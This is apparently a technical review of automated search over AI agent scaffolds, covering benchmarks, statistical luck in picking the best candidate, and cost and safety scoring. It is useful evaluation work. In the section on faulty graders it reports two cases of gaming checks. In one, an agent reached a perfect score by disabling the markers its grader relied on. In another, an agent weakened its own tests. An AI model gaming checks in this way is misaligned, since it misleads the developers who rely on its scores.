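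The traces from SkillsBench help explain why written procedures can fail to help a weak model. Opus loaded at least one skill in 96 percent of its runs, and Qwen3-32B in only 25 percent. Sometimes Qwen3-32B found the right skill but put the request to load it inside a larger command, which the scaffold did not recognise. According to a model that judged the traces, Qwen3-32B followed the instructions in 14 percent of runs after loading a skill, compared with 76 percent for Opus. Its adherence also fell during a run, from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while that of Opus fell from 0.89 to 0.80. In one task, Qwen3-32B treated the procedure as a finished script and gave up when its first attempt failed, without trying the alternatives the skill listed.

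The choice of target mattered far more than the choice of optimizer. On every benchmark, the strongest of the three main targets scored at least 18.6 points higher with its least helpful optimizer than the weakest did with its most helpful one. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend spending money on a stronger target before a stronger optimizer. That advice is of little use to someone who has to work with a particular model, such as an evaluator who wants to know how much it can do.

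### When a scaffold suits another model

The DGM's best SWE-bench agent also raised the scores of other models, from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0 to 33.0 percent with o3-mini. The agent from the Polyglot search, developed with o3-mini, more than doubled that model's score, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8. Zhang and colleagues cite both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the Polyglot gains of about one point are weak support.

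A likely explanation is that the two searches solved different kinds of problem. On SWE-bench, where a fix may involve several files, a tool that can only overwrite whole files handicaps any model. Most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file from scratch, which the Claude models already did fairly well in the plain scaffold, so they may not have had the difficulties that the Polyglot search solved for o3-mini.

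Other results fit this distinction. The program that chooses solved mathematics problems as examples helped all five models that Lee and colleagues tested, since any model can use a relevant example. In the legal experiment, Nemotron benefited from code that repaired its tool calls but not from advice tuned to DeepSeek. Such code works without the model having to follow instructions, whereas a written procedure helps only a model that loads and follows it, as the traces from Qwen3-32B show.

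An old scaffold can also hide a new model's abilities. In the DGM's plain seed scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.0 percent. In the improved scaffold, the newer model scored 59.5 percent and the older one 50.0 percent.

The ARC agent that Meta Agent Search built around GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than a simpler design when run with Claude Sonnet. It is therefore worth testing a new model in a plain scaffold before reusing one tuned to an older model.

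### Whether repeated rounds add up

A developer may want to improve an agent again when new kinds of task arrive, but the second search could undo the gains of the first. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (July 2026) tested whether this happens in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL. They work at RELAI, which makes RELAI-VCL, so they were comparing their own product with its competitors.

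All three methods began with the same GPT-5.5 agent and had 200 rollouts to improve it on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Wang and colleagues tested each resulting agent on those tasks, then added 10 new tasks and tested it on all 22. Each method then had another 200 rollouts to improve its agent on all 22. The "lifelong average" is the mean of the three test scores, in percent.

| Test | Starting agent | GEPA | Meta-Harness | RELAI-VCL |
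|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, after the first search | 62.5 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 79.2 |
| 22 tasks, after the first search | 56.8 | 54.5 | 68.2 | 72.7 |
| 22 tasks, after the second search | 56.8 | 72.7 | 59.1 | 77.3 |
| Lifelong average | 58.7 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 76.4 |

RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that improves the agent on new tasks but makes it fail tasks it could already do. Wang and colleagues argue that this rule protects earlier gains and also filters out narrow tricks, because an edit that breaks nothing else is more likely to be a general improvement. The accepted edits do look general. One makes the agent look for ways to verify its work before it finishes. *Self-Harness* has a similar rule, rejecting edits that lower the score on either of its two sets of tasks.

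There were too few attempts to rank the methods with confidence. Each agent tried each task twice, so the scores on 22 tasks are based on 44 attempts. GEPA fell below the starting agent by one successful attempt, and RELAI-VCL finished ahead of GEPA by two. The lifelong average also counts the original 12 tasks in all three of its parts. The published scores imply that, after the first search, Meta-Harness succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the new tasks, RELAI-VCL in 13, the starting agent in 10 and GEPA in 7. By that measure, Meta-Harness carried over to new tasks at least as well as RELAI-VCL.

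GEPA's prompt provides better evidence of overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first search and 195 in the second, and much of the added text was lessons about particular tasks. Wang and colleagues tested only the version of GEPA that edits prompts, because the version that could also edit code failed to produce a working candidate.

Meta-Harness's first search made the agent better at detecting when a command had finished and at handling badly formed tool calls, which also helped on new tasks. In the second search, every candidate did worse than the starting agent, but the method replaced that agent with one of them. Keeping the starting agent until a candidate beat it would have avoided the loss.

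Jiang and colleagues suggest another reason why gains may not accumulate. Most searches keep or discard whole agents, so two partial repairs of the same fault can end up in different candidates and never be combined. A useless edit can also survive because it is in the same agent as a good one. Their list of failures is meant to prevent both problems.

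## Whether the gains survive a fair comparison

Most of the gains described so far are differences in score between a starting scaffold and the best of many candidates. These differences can overstate how well a search works. The best candidate may have scored well partly by luck. A search also attempts the same tasks many times, and repeated attempts solve more tasks even if the scaffold never changes.

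### The luckiest of sixty candidates

Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, and a typical run of Meta-Harness tests about sixty candidates. Suppose that all sixty are equally good, and that each has a 50 percent chance of solving each task. The standard error of one candidate's score is then

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{89}}\approx 5.3\ \text{percentage points}$$

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of sixty scores will on average be about 2.3 standard errors above the true rate, so the best candidate will score about 62 percent. A developer whose original scaffold scored 50 percent would see a 12-point gain, all of which would disappear when they reran that candidate.

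The problem grows slowly as more candidates are tested. The best of ten would appear to score 58 percent, and the best of a thousand 67 percent. Running each task four times halves the standard error, which lowers the apparent score of the best of sixty to about 56 percent.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, and this shrinks the effect. If a candidate solves task *i* with probability *p_i*, and the average over *n* tasks is *p̄*, then

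$$\sigma^2=\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)-\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n}$$

A task that every candidate always solves, or never solves, adds no random variation to the scores. If a third of the 89 tasks were always solved, a third never, and the rest half the time, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the best of sixty candidates would appear to score 57 percent.

In a real search, some candidates are better than others, so the winner's lead is usually due partly to quality and partly to luck. Testing on fresh tasks removes the part due to luck, which may be why final scores in HarnessOpt-Bench tended to be lower than the best scores during the search.

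### A simple vote against three searches

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found this kind of luck in searches over agent designs. The agents used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and had to solve AIME mathematics competition problems with at most ten model calls per problem.

One study compared ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, with a much simpler method called independent sampling. In this method, an optimizer model writes every scaffold from the same prompt, without seeing any earlier design or score, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds and ShinkaEvolve about 60, while ADAS could run up to 90 tests, including repeat tests after code repairs.

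Each scaffold answered the 30 questions of the 2024 competition three times. The winning scaffold from each of the three searches then answered the 2025 questions, and the accuracy of all three dropped by more than 10 percent. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that explains only part of the drop, because hand-written scaffolds that ask the model the same question five or ten times and take the most common answer lost only about 5 percent. These hand-written scaffolds also beat all three winners on the 2025 questions.

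The winners' scores fell even on the old questions when Gideoni and colleagues ran each question ten times, so the original scores had been partly luck. They estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take more than 60 runs of each question. With three runs, the standard deviation would be a little over 2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points too high by chance, which is enough to account for much of the extra drop.

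After the ten runs, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were indistinguishable. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49 percent chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling. But the methods did not all use the same optimizer models, and the experiment covers one small target model on one type of problem.

The result also fits Lee and colleagues' finding that Meta-Harness produced a better scaffold than independent attempts only when its optimizer could read full traces. In ADAS, the optimizer sees mainly code and scores. Independent sampling may therefore match only searches that give the optimizer little information about each failure.

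Running every candidate 60 times per question would cost too much, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend giving every candidate a short test and then running only the top fifth many more times. They estimate this costs half as much as running every candidate that many times. They also changed the selection rule to pick the scaffold most likely to beat all the others in a single run. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that held up on the 2025 questions and did about as well as a vote among ten answers. For the final score, they recommend at least 300 question runs.

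### Unequal hints

A comparison can also be unfair because of the information in the optimizer model's prompts. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt includes expert hints, such as where to put the larger circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them.

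Giving every method the same prompt does not make a comparison fully fair. Independent sampling and a version that shows the model some earlier programs both did worse with ShinkaEvolve's hints than with a plain prompt. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make but the other methods don't. ADIAS raises the same problem because it searches for public advice on each benchmark.

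### Five attempts at every task

The second way to overstate a search's gains is to ignore how many attempts it makes. If an agent solves a task in 30 percent of attempts, it has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once in five. A search that runs five scaffolds once each on that task will probably record a success even if all five are equally good.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave each of four methods five attempts per task. They tested the methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision that repairs 28 of the 89 tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. All methods started with a plain scaffold whose only tool runs commands.

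- **Parallel sampling** makes five separate attempts with the starting scaffold and submits one of them.
- **Sequential refinement** also keeps the scaffold fixed, but each attempt begins with a summary of the previous one.
- **Scaffold evolution** tries each of five successive scaffolds once on every task, and an optimizer revises the shared scaffold between rounds.
- **Per-task revision**, which Wang and colleagues call "harness scaling", revises the scaffold separately for each task after each attempt.

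The researchers used AHE for scaffold evolution, which requires a written prediction for every edit. To measure what the search itself could discover, they switched off a component that looks for scaffolds others had already tuned to the benchmark. In each experiment, a single model carried out the tasks, summarized the traces and wrote the edits.

They ran the comparison with and without access to the benchmark's tests. With access, the methods could use the test results to guide revisions and to choose an answer or scaffold. Without it, the model had to judge its own work. The table gives average percentages over the three models. "Pass@1" is the success rate of single attempts, and "pass@5" is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts.

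| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task revision | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

With tests, parallel sampling solved 82.0 percent of tasks and scaffold evolution solved 79.0 percent, counting a task as solved if any attempt passes. Parallel sampling has the same score in both columns because the tests are used to choose which of its five attempts to submit, so it submits a passing attempt whenever there is one. Scaffold evolution's lower score, 69.7 percent, is the success rate of single attempts, so the 12-point gap between the two methods comes from comparing different measures.

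Almost all of the remaining 3-point gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 74.1 percent of the tasks with parallel sampling and 64.6 percent with scaffold evolution. Opus did slightly better with parallel sampling (84.8 percent to 83.2), while GPT-5.4 did slightly better with scaffold evolution (89.3 percent to 87.1). For these two stronger models, revising the scaffold four times solved about as many tasks as retrying with the original scaffold.

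The evolved scaffolds raised the success rate of single attempts by only 2.1 points, from 67.6 to 69.7 percent, on the same tasks that had guided the search. Even this gain may be noise, since GPT-5.4 mini's score with the unchanged starting scaffold differed by 2.5 points between the two experiments, at 59.4 percent in one and 56.9 in the other.

Without tests, scaffold evolution did slightly worse on average than a single attempt with the starting scaffold. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. Parallel sampling, in which the model picks the attempt it considers best, helped all three models. Per-task revision gave Opus its best score, 76.0 percent, so changing the scaffold was sometimes worth the attempts.

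Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Opus and a budget of ten. With tests, parallel sampling solved 88.7 percent of the tasks and scaffold evolution solved 86.5 percent at least once. Per-task revision reached 94.4 percent and sequential refinement 93.1 percent, a difference they consider too small to distinguish from chance.

Matching the budget is only fair if the methods are meant for the same use. Someone who wants to solve a particular set of problems and has tests for them can keep trying, and these results suggest that this works at least as well as searching for a scaffold. A developer who wants an agent for future tasks has no tests for those tasks, and so cannot reach the 82.0 percent. Parallel sampling would also multiply the compute needed for every later task by five, whereas a search only has to run once to find a good scaffold, which can then help on thousands of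 tasks. For that developer, the best comparison is between one attempt with the old scaffold and one with the new, on tasks that were not used in the search.

### Thirty-four unseen tasks

Wang and colleagues ran this comparison too. They divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the scaffolds and 34 for the final test. The three models averaged 63.2 percent with the starting scaffold and the same with the evolved one. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, and GPT-5.4 did not change. With a budget of ten, Opus lost 0.3 points.

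They conclude that the searches overfitted severely. The result shows no sign of a general improvement, but the test was small. Each scaffold had 204 attempts (two runs of 34 tasks with three models), and the randomness of those attempts alone could give the difference in scores a standard error of almost 5 points. The test could therefore have missed a real gain of a few points. The ten tasks used to choose the winner were also too few to identify a slightly better scaffold reliably.

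The edits help explain why the gains were small. Scaffold evolution usually began with sensible advice, such as saving work early and copying fragile files before changing them. When that stopped helping, the optimizer added code to enforce the advice, including a check that kept the agent from finishing without the required files. None of this helped with a set of hard tasks that required specialist reasoning or were constrained by limits outside the scaffold.

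Per-task revision produced much narrower edits. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database, but opening the database made the log it needed disappear. The next version of the scaffold included an instruction to back up all the files first, and the agent passed. In another, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset, and the optimizer added facts about that dataset to the prompt. Wang and colleagues observe that a competent agent could often rediscover such information within a single attempt, so storing it saves time more often than it turns a failure into a success.

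They suggest that Terminal-Bench is a poor place to look for gains, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. But scaffolds can clearly make a difference on this kind of task, since Opus's scores with human-built scaffolds ranged from 58.0 to 81.8 percent on the previous version's leaderboard. Still, Opus already scored 69.9 percent on the revised tasks with this study's plain scaffold, so the search may have started from a design with few faults to fix.

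This would also explain why StarHarness gained 15 to 32 points on held-out business tasks. Faults in its default scaffolds, such as requests that the servers rejected, affected many tasks, so a repair made for the search tasks also worked on new ones.

### Adapting the scaffold to one game

Wang and colleagues did find large gains on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which the agent sees as images of a grid. The score for each level is the ratio of the actions a person needed to the actions the agent needed, squared and capped slightly above human performance. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets a quarter of the credit.

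The starting scaffold was a reduced version of VISTA, a human-built scaffold for such games. In one condition the scaffold stayed fixed and the agent revised only its strategy. In another, the agent could also write notes about the game, as in the original VISTA. In a third, it could write notes, procedures, tools and automatic rules at any point during the game. Each condition had a limit of 2,000 actions per game. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games.

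| Model | Fixed scaffold | Notes only | Notes, procedures, tools and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

Full freedom to edit raised both models' scores by about 80 percent. Opus improved on 19 of the 25 games and Terra on 18, which would be unlikely if the changes made no difference. Scores still fell on some games, and Terra's dropped from 100 to 74.3 on one of them.

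The agents mostly wrote and used tools. Opus wrote about 11 per game and ran them 132 times in all. In one game, Terra had to match symbols but misjudged their size. With notes alone, it recorded one failed combination after another and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. With tools, it wrote a program that read the symbols from the pixels and compared them in every rotation and reflection. It then finished the whole game in 256 actions.

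In another game, both versions of Opus solved all eight levels, but the one that could write tools needed 104 actions, compared with 271 for the other version and 388 for people. It had written a program to search for the shortest sequence of moves.

Unlike the held-out test on Terminal-Bench, these results come from an agent that builds a scaffold for one game while playing it, and the reported score is the best it reaches during the run. A program that matches the symbols of one puzzle may be useless in the next. The gain shows that a model can use feedback to build a scaffold for a single task, which is valuable when the task is long, but it does not show that the search found a better scaffold for games in general.

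Part of the gain may also come from being able to run code to inspect the images, which Wang and colleagues say the notes-only version could not do. A developer could have added a general tool for this to the fixed scaffold, and the study does not separate the effect of such a tool from that of letting the agent keep revising its scaffold. Newer models may also leave less room for improvement. The original VISTA, which can only write notes, reportedly got perfect scores on all 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5.

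The gains were smaller on five long games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where the agent writes a program to play a game such as NetHack or to manage a simulated theme park. Each run lasted 12 hours. The fixed scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex, and the revised versions started from them. After every three submissions or two hours, whichever came first, an optimizer paused the agent and considered changes to the scaffold. These pauses counted towards the 12 hours.

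Opus 4.8 averaged 54.7 with revisions and 48.3 without, and GPT-5.4 averaged 49.8 and 45.9. Each figure is again the best score in a run, averaged over two runs. Opus did slightly worse with revisions on one of the five games, and GPT-5.4 on two. The pauses may have lowered scores at first. After two hours on a transport game, GPT-5.4 scored 20.6 with revisions and 49.5 without, although the score with revisions had nearly caught up by the end.

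Wang and colleagues propose that searching over scaffolds is most useful when the tasks are hard enough to leave room for improvement, when they are unfamiliar, so that success depends on adapting to them, and when the environment gives detailed feedback, such as a score for each level instead of a single pass or fail. Both sets of games meet all three conditions, so the experiments cannot show which matters most. The search also adapted scaffolds to a single task in the games but to a whole benchmark in the Terminal-Bench evolution, which makes it harder to attribute the different outcomes to the tasks alone.

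### Faulty graders and unscored costs

A held-out set protects against luck and memorized answers, but not against a fault in the grader. Suppose the grader for the small document agent marks an answer correct if the right figure appears anywhere in it. A candidate that copied every number from the passages would score very well, even on new questions. A search tests many candidates and keeps the highest scorers, so it is more likely than a single developer to find such a fault and build on it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment on invented tool results, the agent with the perfect score had disabled the markers its grader relied on.

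A grader that the agent cannot influence can prevent shortcuts from being rewarded. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent weakened its own tests after its program behaved unexpectedly. The program still failed the benchmark's separate tests, and the optimizer then added a correction to the code and a rule against weakening tests. If the agent's own tests had decided the score, the shortcut would have counted as a success.

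A search can also worsen anything the score doesn't measure. If the score is accuracy alone, the search will select a candidate that gains half a point, even if it uses three times as many tokens or stops refusing dangerous requests. The simplest remedy is to include cost and safety in the score.

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, rank each scaffold *h* by

$$R(h)=\text{accuracy}(h)+\lambda_s\,\text{safety}(h)-\lambda_t\,\text{tokens}(h)$$

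*λ_s* is 1, and *λ_t* is set so that saving 1,000 tokens per task is worth one percentage point of accuracy. If a candidate gains 2 points of accuracy but uses 3,000 more tokens per task, its combined score would fall by one point. The optimizer is a coding agent that receives the combined score, all three measurements and the traces.

The safety tests pair requests that would be dangerous for a particular user with similar requests that are harmless. For example, a user with hepatitis might ask the agent to buy tequila. The score gives equal weight to refusing the dangerous requests and helping with the harmless ones, so an agent that refuses everything or agrees to everything earns only 0.5.

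The searches used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model, and Mukherjee and Tanjim then tested the resulting scaffolds on 12 models. The table compares the complete method with versions that each lack one part, on seven types of ordinary task and three types of safety task.

| Version | Accuracy | Safety | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.539 | 0.781 | 572 |
| Accuracy first, then tokens | 0.520 | 0.735 | 667 |
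| No token term in the score | 0.512 | 0.748 | 641 |
| No written safety guidance | 0.528 | 0.716 | 620 |
| Optimizer sees only the combined score | 0.539 | 0.754 | 640 |

The complete method had or tied for the best result in every column. Mukherjee and Tanjim think that optimizing accuracy first commits the search to a design that uses many tokens, which the second stage can trim but not replace. On fact checking, the two-stage search kept a pair of model calls that used about 1,480 tokens per task. The joint search chose one call, with a second only for doubtful cases, and used about 540 tokens. In the comparison of token use, the joint search was less accurate on that task, at 45.7 percent against 49.5.

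The advantage is smaller on the full set of 17 task types, where the complete method averaged 64.1 percent and the two-stage version 62.6. Results also varied widely by task. At finding names in text, the version without a token term scored 69.1 percent and the complete method 56.2. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute this gap to the pressure to save tokens. But on a set of mathematics problems, the complete method scored 25 points higher than the version without a token term. Their error margins cover differences between models and tasks but not between repeated searches, so some of these gaps may be due to chance in what each search found.

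In the study's headline comparison, the complete method scored 0.781 on safety, and a baseline that optimizes only accuracy scored 0.569. But the baseline used a hand-written scaffold on all the safety tasks, with no search, so the gap does not show that searching for accuracy makes an agent less safe. The table also has no version that removes only safety from the score, so it is unclear how much of the 0.781 comes from including safety in the score.

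Removing the written safety guidance lowered the average safety score by 6.5 points. But in a separate test on requests that could cause physical harm, the search did better when Mukherjee and Tanjim removed both that guidance and the task-specific advice. The optimizer had previously settled on a strategy suggested in the advice, and it found a better one without it.

The comparison with DSPy gives the clearest evidence on token use. On the seven types of ordinary task, the two methods had nearly equal accuracy, 0.539 and 0.542, but the jointly optimized scaffolds used 672 tokens per task and DSPy's used 2,229. Across all 17 task types, however, the jointly optimized scaffolds used about a fifth more tokens than the accuracy-only baseline.

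Because another model judged the safety answers, a search could have found scaffolds that raised that judge's scores without being safer. Mukherjee and Tanjim had a second model, from a different company, rescore 120 of the answers. The two judges disagreed on 8 to 12 percent of them, and the second gave higher scores on two of the three kinds of safety task. That makes it unlikely that the gains came from a quirk of the first judge, although both judges could make the same mistakes.

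## How optimizer models compare with human developers in skill, speed and cost

The searches described so far used different seeds, budgets and tasks, so their results do not show which models are the best optimizers or how they compare with human engineers. Several benchmarks from 2026 keep these conditions fixed and change only the optimizer model.

### Five optimizers on the same four tasks

In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues tested five optimizer models: Kimi K3, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra). Each model had to improve four agents: one for answering questions about office documents (OfficeQA), one for research in a fixed collection of texts (BrowseComp-Plus), one for Terminal-Bench and one for GAIA. The first three starting agents worked but were deliberately naive. The GAIA starting agent did not work, so the optimizer had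 to build one almost from nothing.

Each optimizer worked as a coding agent, either in its developer's scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex, or in the open-source scaffold opencode. Ursekar and colleagues ran each combination twice. Including extra runs on GAIA and with older models, they scored 111 runs.

They divided each set of tasks into three parts. On a fifth of the tasks, the optimizer could read the inputs, results and traces. On two-fifths, it saw only an average score. The remaining two-fifths stayed on a separate server that the optimizer could not access until it had submitted its final scaffold. The budget allowed four full passes over each of the first two parts, which is at most 588 rollouts for OfficeQA.

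The submitted scaffold then attempted every test task three times. With *s₀* for the seed's test score and *s₊* for the final scaffold's, the normalized gain is

$$g=\frac{s_{+}-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

The OfficeQA seed scored 0.341, which left 0.659 to gain. Opus 5 in opencode had a normalized gain of 0.63, so its final scaffold scored 0.341 + 0.63 × 0.659, or about 0.76.

The table gives the average gain in opencode, then the gain in the developer's own scaffold. The last row is an estimate of measurement noise from scoring the same scaffold twice.

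| Optimizer model | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.33 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 / 0.49 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.02 / −0.03 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
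| Noise | ±0.045 | ±0.066 | ±0.054 | ±0.035 |

Opus 5 was clearly the best optimizer on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, while Terra achieved almost nothing on either. The three models in between are hard to rank because repeating the same search could give very different results. For example, Kimi K3's two OfficeQA runs in opencode had gains of 0.23 and 0.59.

Switching the optimizer model changed the gain by 0.142 on average, and switching the optimizer's own scaffold changed it by 0.079. Scaffolds built by the models' developers had no consistent advantage over opencode, although both GPT models did much better on GAIA in Codex.

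Ursekar and colleagues also had older models improve DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scaffold for OfficeQA. Over five GPT releases, the gain rose at every step, from 0.03 to 0.49. Gains from five Claude Opus releases ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 without a steady rise, though the newest beat the oldest by more than the noise. In the GPT series, better scaffolds from newer models raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's final score from about 0.36 to 0.66 with no change to its weights. These results cover one task and two model families, so they are weak evidence of how fast optimizers improve in general.

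### What the better optimizers did

Ursekar and colleagues found that optimizers tended to achieve larger gains when they changed more of the agent's eight adjustable parts, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.88 on the four tasks. Optimizers that changed more parts also made more edits overall, so the gains may come from effort rather than variety. Changing many parts did not guarantee a gain, since one optimizer changed three-quarters of them, made seven edits and then submitted the original seed.

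Reading more of the evaluation output was associated with smaller gains (correlations between −0.31 and −0.64). The optimizer asked for detailed sections of a trace in only 7 of the 111 runs. These findings seem to contradict those of Lee and colleagues, whose search did far better with full traces than without them. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) also argues that the quality of the diagnosis is the bottleneck, and reports that a frontier optimizer worked better from raw records than from a tidier version. Lee and colleagues' controlled comparison is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, since an optimizer may read more because it is stuck. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the score for each task may also have been enough to show where the agent was failing.

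Six months earlier, optimizers made a narrower range of changes. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested eight optimizer configurations on five tasks, three times each, for 120 runs. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the target was GPT-4.1 mini, and each search could request only eight evaluations. The optimizers mostly rewrote prompts, even when they could change the whole program. In the main HarnessOpt-Bench runs, optimizers edited the prompt in 77 of 80 cases and the agent's control loop in 73. Newer models may tend to make broader changes, or the deliberately poor seeds may have had more faults outside the prompt.

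### Training a model for the job

A developer can also train a model specifically to improve scaffolds. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, did this with a model of 9 billion parameters. It reads a batch of the target's failures and writes a patch, which is code that can add advice before the target acts, block or correct an action, and help the target recover afterwards. The unchanged target then repeats the whole batch of *n* tasks. With *R* for the score on a task, the patch earns the reward

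$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i^{\text{patched}}-R_i^{\text{original}}\right)$$

A patch that repairs three tasks out of ten and breaks one gets a reward of 0.2, and a patch that does not run gets no reward. In training, the model writes eight patches for each batch, and the update makes the model more likely to write patches like the better ones.

The trained model's patches raised Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate on online shopping, household tasks and database queries from 44.3 to 53.6 percent. Shao and colleagues also prompted six much larger models to write patches. With the best of these, GLM-5.2, the success rate reached 48.8 percent, and with GPT-5.5 it reached 47.9. ReAct prompting without a patch reached 47.5.

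The larger models had a single attempt and could not rerun the target to see whether the patch worked, whereas an engineer or a coding agent in a Meta-Harness search can. The comparison therefore tests how well a model can guess a fix from a list of failures. When each editor saw ten failures and its patch ran on 1,270 other tasks, the trained model's patches raised success by 8.9 points, while those of Qwen3.5-397B lowered it by 4.3 and those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.4. The trained model also wrote patches for 20 targets it had never seen in training, and every target's average improved, by 7.1 points overall.

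Training can also help a small model use the results of an earlier search. *Turbo Harness* (2026) turns the records of a finished search into a playbook that an editor model uses to adapt the scaffold to each case. On a set of coding tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target, a scaffold from Meta-Harness scored 50.7 percent. A trained 9-billion-parameter editor with the playbook raised this to 64.0 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 as the editor, with the same playbook but no special training, reached 61.3. Without the playbook, the trained editor reached only 49.3.

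Training a model on a related skill seems to make it better at designing scaffolds. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on machine-learning competitions, where it had to run experiments for hours and build on the results. They then had it design a scaffold for GPT-4.1-nano on AIME mathematics problems. Gideoni and colleagues had found that a simple vote beat three automated searches on this kind of task. On problems from other years, the trained model's scaffold scored 43.7 percent, compared with 23.3 percent for the scaffold from the same model before training, 24.8 percent for a vote among five answers, and 48.1 percent for a scaffold by the larger GLM-5.3.

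The winning scaffolds used 8 or 9 model calls per problem, while the vote used five. The extra calls can't fully explain the win, because an intermediate version of the trained model produced a scaffold that scored 38.1 percent with 3.5 calls. These results contradict the earlier one, but the optimizers and test problems differed, and Du and colleagues did not test a vote among ten.

*JoMoHa* (2026) trains the model that writes the scaffold together with the model that solves the tasks, using the outcome of each run to update both.

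### Comparisons with scaffolds that people built

A direct test would give engineers and an optimizer model the same starting design, tasks, number of rollouts and time, then compare their results on held-out tasks. No one seems to have published such a test. The available comparisons are between automated searches that ran for hours or days and finished scaffolds that people spent an unknown amount of time building.

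HarnessOpt-Bench compares optimizers' results with those of existing scaffolds. Ursekar and colleagues replaced each seed with five existing scaffolds: opencode, Goose, OpenHands, mini-swe-agent and Terminus 2. The target model and the test tasks stayed the same, and nobody adapted these scaffolds to the tasks. The table converts the optimizers' gains into final scores so that they can be compared with the scaffolds' scores.

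| Task | Seed | Optimizers, average | Optimizers, best | Existing scaffolds, average | Existing scaffolds, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| GAIA | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The best optimizer and the best existing scaffold score within 0.03 of each other on three tasks, and the existing scaffold scores much higher on Terminal-Bench. On those three tasks, a developer could have gotten nearly all of the best optimizer's gain by installing free software, but only by choosing the right package. Mini-swe-agent was the best existing scaffold on two tasks, a different one was best on each of the others, and opencode did worse than the naive seed on BrowseComp-Plus. The optimizers were also at a disadvantage because they had to start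 from the seed. A search that started from the best existing scaffold might have improved on it.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds built by nine optimizer models with scaffolds that people had designed for the same kinds of task. The target model was again DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each optimizer had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to turn a minimal seed into a single scaffold for web research, office work and general assistance. It could test its versions on 160 tasks, and the final score came from another 448.

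| Scaffold | Research | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| By GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| By Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| By Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

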